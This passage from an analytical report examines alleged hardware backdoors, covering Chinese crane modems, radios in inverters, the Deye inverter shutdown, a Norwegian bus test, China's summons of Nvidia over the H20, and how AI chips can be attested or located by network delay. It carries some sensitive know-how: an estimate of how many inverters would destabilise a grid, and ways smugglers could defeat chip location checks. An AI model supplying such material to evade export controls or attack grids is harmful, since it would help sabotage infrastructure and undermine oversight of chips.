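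The committees accepted much of that explanation in their final report in September 2024. They concluded that the modems "were intended for the collection of usage data on certain equipment", but still called them a significant backdoor vulnerability, according to The Record. A modem installed to count crane movements can also let an intruder in. The committees did not specify exactly what the modems were. They also reported that ZPMC had asked ports for remote access to its cranes, and that many contracts let other companies' critical components go to ZPMC for installation. ZPMC could therefore tamper with parts it had not made.

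ZPMC denied installing the modems, according to the Houston Herald. It also told the committees that it could not answer written questions without consulting the Chinese government. That supports the American worry about Beijing's control over Chinese companies, but it is not evidence of what the modems did. The American Association of Port Authorities, which represents port operators, said it knew of no security breach caused by any crane at an American port.

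The crane case reaches the second grade of evidence, "component found". The cranes contained parts that the contracts did not list, but the public does not know who installed them, and the committees did not show that anyone had misused them. The committees put some of their findings in a classified annex.

In February 2024, the US Coast Guard ordered operators of Chinese-made cranes to take cybersecurity measures. By then, its specialists had examined 92 of the more than 200 such cranes in the country. It issued a second order that November, and it keeps the detailed requirements secret. The Biden administration imposed a 25% tariff on Chinese cranes in September 2024. The Trump administration introduced a 100% tariff in November 2025 but almost immediately suspended it for a year under a trade truce with Beijing. Tariffs may lead ports to buy their next cranes elsewhere, but they don't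 address the modems on existing cranes.

### Radios in solar inverters and batteries

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. On 14 May 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that American experts who dismantle grid equipment had found that some Chinese inverters contained communication devices not mentioned in the product documents. One of the two said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios, according to the Reuters text republished by TechCentral.

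Most inverters have a remote connection for updates and maintenance. Utilities usually install a firewall to stop the inverter from communicating directly with China. A hidden cellular radio would be more dangerous because its signals would bypass the firewall.

Reuters could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. Neither the experts nor the government published the manufacturers' names, the models, photographs of the parts, or any record of what the radios had transmitted. It is unclear whether the radios had active SIM cards or could send commands to the electronics that control power. The trade magazine pv magazine could not verify the claims, and Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo". The sources described a physical part, but no one has published an example, so the claim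 remains an allegation.

A mundane explanation would also fit the report. Manufacturers often use one circuit board in several models and countries, because leaving an unadvertised radio on a shared board costs less than designing a separate one. A buyer could fairly complain that the radio was undocumented, but that would not make it a tool of sabotage.

In September 2025 Reuters reported that the US Federal Highway Administration had warned of undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery controllers. Road agencies use such equipment to power signs and traffic cameras. The warning advised them to scan for unexpected radio signals and to disable or remove any radios they found. It is stronger evidence than the earlier account from two unnamed people because it came from a government agency, but it identified no manufacturer. In May 2025 the industry association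 Green Power Denmark reported unexplained components on imported circuit boards for energy equipment. As a precaution, Lithuania has legally barred Chinese companies since May 2025 from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations.

The FCC banned new foreign-made inverters in July 2026. Its notice quoted a security finding that vulnerabilities in the inverters' remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters" (FCC, 2026). The government's case did not depend on hidden radios. In August the FCC limited the ban to inverters designed to work with the grid that have, or can accept, a wired or wireless remote connection, which includes those with an empty slot for a modem. According to an FCC fact sheet, models already authorised can stay on sale, and their makers can still send software updates that protect consumers.

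### How many inverters it would take to disrupt a grid

At every moment, a power grid has to produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use. If a large amount of generation disappears, the turbines still connected have to supply the difference, which slows them down and lowers the grid's frequency from its normal level, 50 hertz in Europe. Reserve power stations respond within seconds, but if the frequency drops to about 49 hertz, automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid.

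The grid of continental Europe keeps about 3 gigawatts (GW) of fast reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of its two largest generating units. A home inverter might supply 5 kilowatts in full sun, so 600,000 of them switching off together would use up the whole reserve:

600,000 × 5 kW = 3,000,000 kW = 3 GW

Switching off 1.2 million inverters would remove 6 GW and leave a gap of 3 GW. Electricity use falls by roughly 1% for each hertz the frequency drops, because many motors slow down. If customers were using 300 GW, a drop of one hertz would cut use by 3 GW and close the gap, but the frequency would then be 49 hertz and the disconnections would begin.

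This estimate is rough. The frequency would briefly dip lower before settling, increasing the danger, but power stations outside the formal reserve would help hold it up. The scale seems about right, judging by a fault in November 2006 that split the European grid and left its western part about 9 GW short. The frequency fell to around 49 hertz, and some 15 million households lost power.

The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents competitors of the Chinese companies, estimated in 2025 that Chinese-made inverters handled over 200 GW of Europe's solar capacity. An attacker could remove 6 GW by switching off only about 3% of that, but would have to reach inverters from several brands or one very large one, and strike on a sunny day. According to the American security finding quoted in projectfinance.law's *Foreign Inverter Ban*, manufacturers might also make inverters add power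 to the grid, which could upset local voltages and damage equipment.

An attacker would not need the manufacturer's help either. In March 2025 the security company Forescout published new vulnerabilities in inverter systems from three leading vendors, the Chinese companies Sungrow and Growatt and the German company SMA, and explained how attackers could use hijacked inverters to disrupt a grid. Buying from Europe would therefore not remove the risk.

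### The Deye shutdown

In mid-November 2024, some American homeowners found that their inverters from the Chinese company Deye had stopped working. According to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, an on-screen message said the inverters were not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom and told owners whom to contact. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, wrote that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements.

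The American company Sol-Ark sells inverters with Deye hardware and software under its own brand. Other sellers had been importing Deye-branded inverters, which competed with Sol-Ark's. Sol-Ark told heise online, for the article *Photovoltaics*, that it had no control over Deye's actions. It offered the affected households a possible solution, though it had not sold them the inverters.

Deye told heise online that only "a few inverters" had displayed the message and that the company had not remotely controlled or affected any of them. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display the message if the check fails. Deye called this a safety measure, because the inverters lacked the certification that American safety standards require.

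Deye's denial leaves open the possibility that it disabled the inverters remotely. If they request authorisation from a company server, Deye can disable them by changing the server's response, without sending a command to any particular house. The statement quoted by heise online did not specify whether the inverters contact a server or check something stored inside the machine. But they had previously worked in the same homes, so either Deye changed something remotely or a condition built into the inverters took effect. For the owner, the result is much the same as if an employee had switched the inverter off.

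This is the clearest case in which a function designed by a Chinese manufacturer disabled equipment abroad against its owners' wishes. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government was involved, and the motive seems to have been commercial. But a government that can give orders to a manufacturer could use the same check, and a company that makes AI chips could in principle build a similar check into its chips.

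### The Norwegian bus test

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses in 2025 in the "Lion Cage", its name for a site inside a mountain at Sandvika, according to Bus-News. The rock blocked outside signals, so the testers could tell what each bus was trying to send and receive. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

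The Yutong bus's cameras had no internet connection, so the testers found no risk that it was sending out video. But Yutong could use a modem with a Romanian SIM card to reach the system that controls the battery and power supply, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The testers also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. An outsider might have been able to exploit them without Yutong's knowledge, but the provider has since fixed them.

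The Associated Press headline *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) was more definite than Ruter's conclusion. Ruter had found a route to the power controls and inferred what Yutong could do with it, but did not report that anyone had stopped a bus this way.

Yutong called remote control or shutdown from China technically impossible, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). The company said that the bus's communication unit had no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates needed the operator's approval and changed only comfort functions, displays and diagnostic software. Ruter agreed that nobody could drive the buses remotely, but the two accounts conflict over the power supply. Ruter's account is more convincing because its testers examined a bus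 and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem in more than 100 of its own vehicles. But it has not published enough technical detail for others to repeat the test.

The VDL bus had no remote access because it could not receive updates over the air. Ruter was comparing an older bus with a brand-new one, and a newer European model may well have a similar connection, so the comparison does not show that European buses are safer. The Danish operator Movia, also quoted by the Associated Press, said the Norwegian advisers had stressed that the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics. The Yutong connection was also poorly hidden, and electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) argued that a deliberate backdoor would have been harder to find. This is a fair point, but a manufacturer with an openly acknowledged update link has no need to hide a second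 one.

The case shows a capability, the third grade of evidence, but no misuse. Ruter kept the buses and began to install firewalls and a system that delays incoming signals, so its staff can examine updates before they reach a bus. In Britain, the Transport Secretary wrote in May 2026 that Yutong's updates there are done in workshops, not remotely, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Yutong had built just over 600 of England's buses, about 2% of the total. If those buses still have working modems, Yutong may still be able to access them remotely, even though it is not supposed to update them that way.

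### The American rule on connected vehicles

The United States acted against this risk before many Chinese cars reached its roads. In January 2025, BIS (2025) issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles. It covers the hardware and software that link a car to outside networks, such as cellular and Bluetooth modules, and automated-driving software. The software bans start with model year 2027 and the hardware bans with model year 2030. From model year 2027, manufacturers with close enough ties to China or Russia also cannot sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

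BIS warned that hostile states could use these parts to collect data on drivers and "remotely manipulate vehicles", as quoted by WorldECR (2025). As with the bans on Huawei, it did not need to show that anyone had done so. The rule as issued applies only to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not cover a city bus like the one Ruter tested. BIS planned a separate rule for commercial vehicles, according to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*.

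### Why a maintenance link can also be a sabotage link

To fix a fault in a bus's battery software remotely, the manufacturer has to contact the bus, get the battery controller to accept new firmware, and restart it. A saboteur would follow the same steps with firmware that keeps the battery disconnected. The same modem can deliver either firmware, and the manufacturer can sign both, so an engineer who finds the modem can't tell from it whether it is meant for repairs or sabotage.

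An engineer can, however, trace what the modem can reach. A modem that only counts crane movements needs to send data but not receive commands. If it is wired only to a sensor, or through a device that lets data out but not in, nobody can use it to stop the crane. If it connects to the crane's controller, its stated purpose does little to prevent that. Investigators would reveal more by publishing the wiring than by reporting another undocumented modem.

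Operators need to know about a connection before they can put a firewall on it, record its traffic or remove the SIM card. Ruter could do this with the Yutong bus because the bus had only one route to its critical systems. Operators can also delay each update until they have tried it on a few buses, though firmware with a delayed trigger could pass that trial and still stop the whole fleet months later.

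## China's summons of Nvidia over the H20 (July and August 2025)

When the CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, it relied on what Americans had said about tracking and disabling chips. It did not claim to have found anything inside an H20, and nobody has published a technical finding against the chip since. American complaints about Chinese cranes and inverters, by contrast, began with parts that investigators said they had found.

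### From the licence requirement to the summons

Nvidia had sold the H20 in China since late 2023, according to *For Nvidia*, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy (Chen, 2025). On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to export the chip to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a stock-market filing (Nvidia, 2025). In its quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion before the rule took effect and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

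The Trump administration reversed its decision in mid-July, and Jensen Huang announced in Beijing that sales would resume. Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the Republican chairman of the House China committee and several leading Democratic senators objected to the reversal. In China, scepticism grew after two members of Trump's cabinet called the H20 outdated and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the reversal, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

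The Ministry of State Security issued its warning about foreign chips in the same month, recommending that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. About a week before the summons, Trump's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. American and Chinese officials then held trade talks in Stockholm, and the CAC summoned Nvidia a few days after the talks ended.

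### What the CAC claimed

The CAC's statement is only a few sentences long. In Geopolitechs' translation, it begins by saying that Nvidia's chips had recently "been exposed for having serious security issues". The official English version, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), uses the more cautious "alleged" instead of "exposed", which implies that the issues are real. Neither version identifies who exposed or alleged them.

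The CAC was right that American lawmakers had called for trackable chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. But a bill that would require tracking is hardly evidence that the chips already report their location, and its sponsors proposed it because they thought exporters were not already tracking them.

The most important claim was that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "mature". The CAC did not say that the H20 contained this technology, and a company can develop a technology without putting it in every product. Caixin Global's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) nevertheless reported that the CAC had said technology built into the H20 gave the chip a backdoor vulnerability.

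The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials. This came close to assuming that the backdoors existed, and it left Nvidia to prove that they didn't. Documents alone could not prove this, because the CAC would still have to check that the chips matched them. Neither side has published what Nvidia submitted.

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law but no specific articles. Geopolitechs identifies an article in each law that lets officials summon a company when they discover significant risks. These articles mainly concern organisations that run networks or process data, so they don't fit a chip supplier well. Another article sets a fine for a supplier that refuses to fix a flaw in its product, but the maximum is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which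 Nvidia earned from the H20 about every two minutes in early 2025.

The risk for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review like Micron's. A summons is not a penalty and does not start such a review. Chen notes that the Chinese government took no further action after it summoned Walmart in March 2025.

### Who had called the technology mature

Ten days after the summons, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, offered two likely sources for the CAC's claim. Its *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) credited Foster with the claim that the technology was mature and also cited a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

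Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He told Reuters for *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025) that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts agreed. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracked AI chips in its own data centres. But the method was not widely used, and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said it would show only roughly which country a chip was in.

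Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting if they lacked an American export licence. Reuters described this as technically harder than checking their location, and Foster said only that it was time to discuss with manufacturers how it might work. His interview therefore supports calling tracking "mature", but not remote shutdown.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a more detailed scheme in which an AI chip would need an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A chip without a current key would stop working. CNAS wrote that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the necessary features, but that AI chips had only some of the components. It also wrote that existing protections could not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that leading companies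 would need 18 months to four years to make the system secure enough.

Yuyuan Tantian repeated the point about existing features but left out both that estimate and CNAS's statement that its proposals did not require secret monitoring or backdoors. Neither Foster nor CNAS claimed that the H20 contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off.

A Chinese official could still find the CNAS report alarming. It suggested that firmware updates could soon add an early form of the operating licence to chips sold in places where smuggling was likely. Such a licence would be a kill switch even if Nvidia disclosed it. CNAS also suggested that Washington might relax export limits for lower-risk Chinese customers if chipmakers added the security features.

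Yuyuan Tantian hinted, without giving evidence, that the approval of H20 sales might be part of such a bargain. If Chen's date is right, Nvidia was already selling the H20 when CNAS published its proposal in January 2024. In that case, the proposal could not have influenced the chip's original hardware, though the timing does not rule out an influence on later firmware.

### Technical allegations in state media

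News outlets around the world overstated the authority of a commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" when they reported on 1 August that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had published it. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that it had never appeared in the newspaper. Meng Fanzhe, an editor in the paper's commentary section, had written it for a WeChat account, where he also presented it in a chatty video. The project's director, David Bandurski, considered it an attempt to intimidate Nvidia and not a formal statement of the leadership's views.

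Yuyuan Tantian's article of 10 August, a more technical attack, described how Nvidia could add a shutdown circuit to the part of the H20 that manages its power. Once the chip had run for a set time, or reached a certain temperature or voltage, the circuit would cut the power or make the voltage unstable. Alternatively, the firmware that starts the chip could check the chip's location or authorisation and not start it if the check failed. The article also warned that updates to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use, could activate a backdoor, after which a connected system might leak files or record what its users typed.

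These methods are plausible in principle. An unnamed expert from Qianxin, a Chinese security company, told the account that a shutdown circuit would be relatively easy to add during production but expensive, and that software would give an attacker more flexibility. The article also reasonably noted that disabling the H20 would hardly affect customers elsewhere, because Nvidia sold it almost only in China.

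But Yuyuan Tantian described what Nvidia could build, and it reported no test of an H20. Its simplest example was a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use. A server running day and night reaches 500 hours in about three weeks, so Chinese companies that had used H20s for months would have noticed the shutdowns. They could not so easily rule out a longer timer or a more unusual trigger.

The article also complained that the H20 had only about a fifth of the computing power of the H100, a more advanced Nvidia chip. It said the H20 fell short of China's energy-saving standard, performing 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt instead of the required 0.5 trillion. Neither complaint concerned backdoors, and the H20's computing power was low because of American export limits. The account concluded that consumers could choose not to buy the chip. Like the Chinese industry association that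 attacked Intel in 2024, it seems to have been trying to discourage buyers as well as warn them.

### Nvidia's denial

On the day of the summons, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. David Reber, its chief security officer, gave a longer reply in a 5 August blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He did not mention China, the CAC or the H20. Much of the post argued against American "pundits and policymakers" who wanted kill switches in chips, so Nvidia was using its reply to China to oppose US proposals.

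Reber compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake. He argued that hackers could exploit any such control. By contrast, he said, Nvidia's software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and security fixes works with the user's knowledge and consent.

Reber also presented the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access makes a product less secure and less trusted. But the flaw Matt Blaze found in the chip helped users avoid surveillance, so it is a weaker example of the danger from hackers than Reber suggested. Yuyuan Tantian argued that Clipper's failure had led Washington to arrange its backdoors secretly, but gave no example of a backdoor that resulted.

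Reber's broad denial did not rule out everything a Chinese buyer might fear. He did not claim that Nvidia's chips were free of accidental vulnerabilities, and he could not guarantee that no one would tamper with them in transit. He objected most strongly to controls hardwired into a chip, but Nvidia could deliver an operating licence through firmware instead. He did not mention location tracking, though by his reasoning tracking software would be acceptable if the user agreed to install it.

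He promised that Nvidia would never build in a backdoor, but no company can guarantee that its government will not order one. He also named independent validation as part of good security, but did not offer Chinese customers an independent test of the H20.

### Trackers in server shipments

On 13 August Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China (full report in The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. Five others in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from the American manufacturers Dell and Supermicro, usually in the packaging.

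People involved in the supply chain said a 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone. The sources said BIS was typically involved and the FBI sometimes took part. Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme.

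The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* notes that the American government has not officially confirmed the practice, and Reuters could not establish how often it happened. The evidence doesn't amount to a documented operation, but it is much better than the evidence against the H20. Seven people described actual shipments, and American investigators have used trackers for decades to follow other restricted goods, such as aircraft parts.

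A tracker in a box is separate from the chip and cannot switch it off. Investigators were also looking for smuggled chips, so a Chinese company that bought H20s legally was an unlikely target. A tracker inside a server is more troubling for Beijing. If American officials put it there during shipping, this was interdiction, like the NSA's altering of routers, though for a much narrower purpose. The sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where.

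China's state news agency responded with *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (Zeng, 2025), a commentary that attributed the trackers to "the instincts of a surveillance empire". Zeng quoted Reber's parking-brake comparison, part of Nvidia's defence, to criticise American policy. Zeng also wrote that the Chip Security Act might allow chips to be disabled remotely without the user's consent. According to the text quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, the Act does not require a kill switch.

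### Why the CAC acted

The concern may well have been genuine. People close to the CAC told Chen that it feared the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely, and wanted to warn American chipmakers. American politicians and researchers had openly discussed how to do this. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that in the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities also discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work. That emphasis suggests they were worried about security, because officials who only wanted to help Chinese chipmakers would care just as much about sales to private companies.

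*H20 Hate From Official China*, by Schneider and Zhang, suggests that by criticising the H20, Chinese diplomats could avoid treating its approval as a favour they had to repay in the trade talks. The criticism could also push Nvidia to lower its prices and to lobby against tracking laws in Washington. Reber's post did argue against kill switches, though Nvidia had commercial reasons to do that anyway. Chen thinks the summons was aimed mainly at a domestic audience, because Beijing wanted to look strong after Trump's AI Action Plan.

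Support for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers is a third plausible motive. One data-centre operator told the Financial Times that buying H20s had become "politically incorrect" where Chinese alternatives existed. But Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, and the Financial Times also reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia rejects China’s H20 GPU security concerns amid renewed US export controls* reported that Charlie Chai of the research firm 86Research expected mainly symbolic pressure because Chinese developers depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. This reliance on Nvidia would explain why the CAC did not immediately ban the H20.

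The fear of future American control was probably real, and trade and industrial policy probably influenced when and how publicly the CAC acted. The CAC is less likely to have believed that the H20 already had a working kill switch. Chinese data centres had been running the chips since well before the export ban, so a regulator with that belief would have had reason to act in May, when Foster described his plan, whether or not new sales were allowed. In its 31 July statement, the CAC did not tell the owners of those chips to disconnect them or take any other action.

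## Whether a data-centre GPU can be tracked or switched off from afar

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, can prove its identity to a distant computer, which can then estimate the chip's location from how quickly it responds. Both checks need the cooperation of whoever runs the server. Nvidia can also make its GPUs less useful by withholding software, but nobody has publicly shown that it can shut one down remotely. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s claim that the technology was mature was therefore much closer to the truth for tracking than for remote shutdown.

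### How a GPU proves its identity

What a chip can prove depends on its generation. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, the H100, H200 and H20 to Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to Blackwell. Vera Rubin is the newest. On the generations that support it, remote attestation works in five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each chip its own secret key, fixed in the silicon, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
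2. When the GPU starts, it records a fingerprint of its firmware, a number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The checking computer sends a random number, or nonce. It is different every time, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. Software on the server hands the nonce to the GPU. The GPU puts it in a report with the fingerprints and signs the report with a key that its certificates trace back to Nvidia.
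5. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia prepares for each firmware version. It then returns a pass or a fail.

The checker can also use an Nvidia service to see whether a chip's certificate is still valid. A pass means the chip is genuine and runs firmware Nvidia approves. It does not show where the chip is, who owns it or what it is computing.

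The GPU normally has no internet connection of its own, so it can send such a report only if software on the server requests and forwards it. Customers can also check the report on their own machines with Nvidia's local verifier. This keeps the report private, but the reference values still come from Nvidia.

According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Hopper was the first generation of Nvidia GPUs to support confidential computing, which protects data from the server's operator while the GPU works on it. The system includes attestation, which lets a customer check that the chip is genuine before sending it secrets. But Nvidia says its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can still collect operating data from Hopper chips, which include the H20 and H200, the two chips at the centre of the dispute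 with Beijing.

### How delay limits distance

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server sends a question and receives the answer t milliseconds later, the signal has had time to cover at most 200t km. Half of that was the return journey, so the chip is no more than 100t km away:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km. The nearest part of mainland China, the island province of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, and an answer from there would take almost 20 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in mainland China, but it could be in Malaysia, which is just across a narrow strait, or in parts of Indonesia.

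The 100t rule assumes ordinary fibre. A radio signal travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious checker would use 150t instead. That raises the limit in the example to 750 km, which still excludes China. The chip also needs time to prepare its answer, so it is probably closer than the calculated limit. The checker should not subtract an assumed preparation time, because someone might speed up that step and use the saved time to hide a longer distance.

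A slow answer proves much less, because one that takes 25 milliseconds could have come from southern China or from a building next to the server in Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that indirect routes and network congestion make delay a less reliable measure of distance. An operator can also add delay to make a nearby chip look distant, but cannot do the reverse.

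Using more servers narrows down a chip's location if several of them get fast replies. It will not locate a smuggled chip if the operator delays every reply. The check works better if legitimate operators have to show that their chips are where they should be by replying quickly to a nearby server. Repeated failures can then be investigated, though the cause may only be a poor connection.

The answer also has to come from the right chip. Otherwise a smuggler could send the GPU to China and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in its place. Attestation prevents this if the chip signs each new nonce with its own key, which the decoy does not have. The decoy could forward the nonce to China and wait for the signature, but the extra distance would add a detectable delay.

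### Prototypes and accuracy

Developers have already built location checks for the H100, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The Fund says the method finds a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km) and needs only a software update. It campaigns for a law requiring such checks and gives no test results to support the 50-mile figure. A CSET analysis, reported in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*, found that even in the best conditions such a system could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 km.

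By the 100t rule, 80 km corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, and 20 km to 0.2 milliseconds. To get answers that fast, the checker needs a server close to the data centre and a very direct connection. Fast answers matter most near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China, while a server in Singapore could accept a much slower one.

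In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate the method as highly effective and think it could be in use within about a year. They note that it shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when smugglers may well divert them. They would use it as a first check, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. The method gets no response from a chip that is switched off or disconnected, and it cannot show whether a chip in the right building is being used by the wrong customer.

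The other main weakness is that a well-equipped laboratory might extract the key from the chip and install it in a decoy. Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Extracting the key would take skill and money, so a government could more plausibly do it than a small reseller.

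Tee and Happel proposed identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their program makes the chip's many small processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies between chips, so the results serve as a fingerprint. The checker sends a number that changes the conditions of the race, so an operator cannot replay an old result. In tests on 24 rented H200s, with ten runs for each of two such numbers, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%.

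This method is promising for recognising a chip, but it cannot yet locate one. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km by the 100t rule. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an operator could hide extra distance in such variations, or speed up the program to gain time. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as a chip ages or changes temperature, or stay distinct among many thousands of chips.

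### How Fleet Intelligence works

In December 2025 Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, and it made the software generally available on 11 May 2026. It is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The operator installs a small program called an agent on each server and enrols the agent with a code linked to the operator's account. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the agent gets its data from the GPU's driver and Nvidia's monitoring software, and sending that data to a remote service is optional. Once enrolled, the agent sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

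The agent reports the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, workload and errors. It also reports on the server's main processor, disks, network and operating system, and on which GPUs are installed. Nvidia runs the service that stores the data, and the operator sees them on a dashboard. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Nvidia also collects anonymous information about faults from all users.

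Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data, not a customer's AI models or documents. But records of workload and power use can show when a company is training a large model and roughly how much equipment it is using. Even a Chinese AI company that trusted the chips would have good reason to keep this information from an American supplier.

Nvidia has published the agent's code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute it, and a customer can write sample output to a file to see what the agent collects. These checks help guard against a hidden function in the agent, but they do not cover the GPU's firmware, which Nvidia keeps closed, or what Nvidia does with the data it receives.

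The operator can also stop the reports. Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent's manual, gives a command that deletes the enrolment details. The agent then sends nothing until someone enrols it again. An offline mode saves the data to local files. The agent can read the GPU's state but cannot change its settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* therefore concluded that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off chips it found in China.

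Nvidia has said less about how the service determines location. An Nvidia official told reporters in December 2025 that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the current version similarly, as combining delay with other measurements.

The manuals describe a simpler system that groups machines into "compute zones", such as data centres or countries. In version 1.1 the customer assigned machines to these zones on the dashboard, and later the agent did this. But the operator can still type in the zone's name when enrolling the agent, so the name alone does not prove where a machine is. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention new delay measurements in version 1.5, but describe them as a way to monitor performance and solve problems.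 TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify location during audits.

It is unclear whether the GPU itself signs the reply that Nvidia times. If only the software agent replies, the delay shows where the agent's server is, and an operator could put that server away from the GPU. An agent-only reply seems more likely for Hopper chips, because Fleet Intelligence does not attest them. Nvidia has published neither an accuracy figure nor an independent test.

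Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November 2026, when Nvidia made it compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. A month earlier, an Nvidia spokesperson had said that tens of millions of the company's GPUs were in service in approved countries. If the two figures count similar chips, the software covered well under 1% of them. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A smuggler would not install the software. Nvidia could notice that an enrolled chip had stopped reporting, but a broken server would look the same.

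### Withholding updates and licences

Nvidia could make a GPU gradually less useful by ending support for it. This would require no hidden function, because Nvidia decides which drivers and firmware to sign and release. The chip would keep working with its old software, but known vulnerabilities would go unpatched and newer AI programs might eventually not run on it. Cutting off a single customer would be hard, since anyone can download most of Nvidia's drivers and pass them on. The cut-off would also affect an isolated data centre, but slowly.

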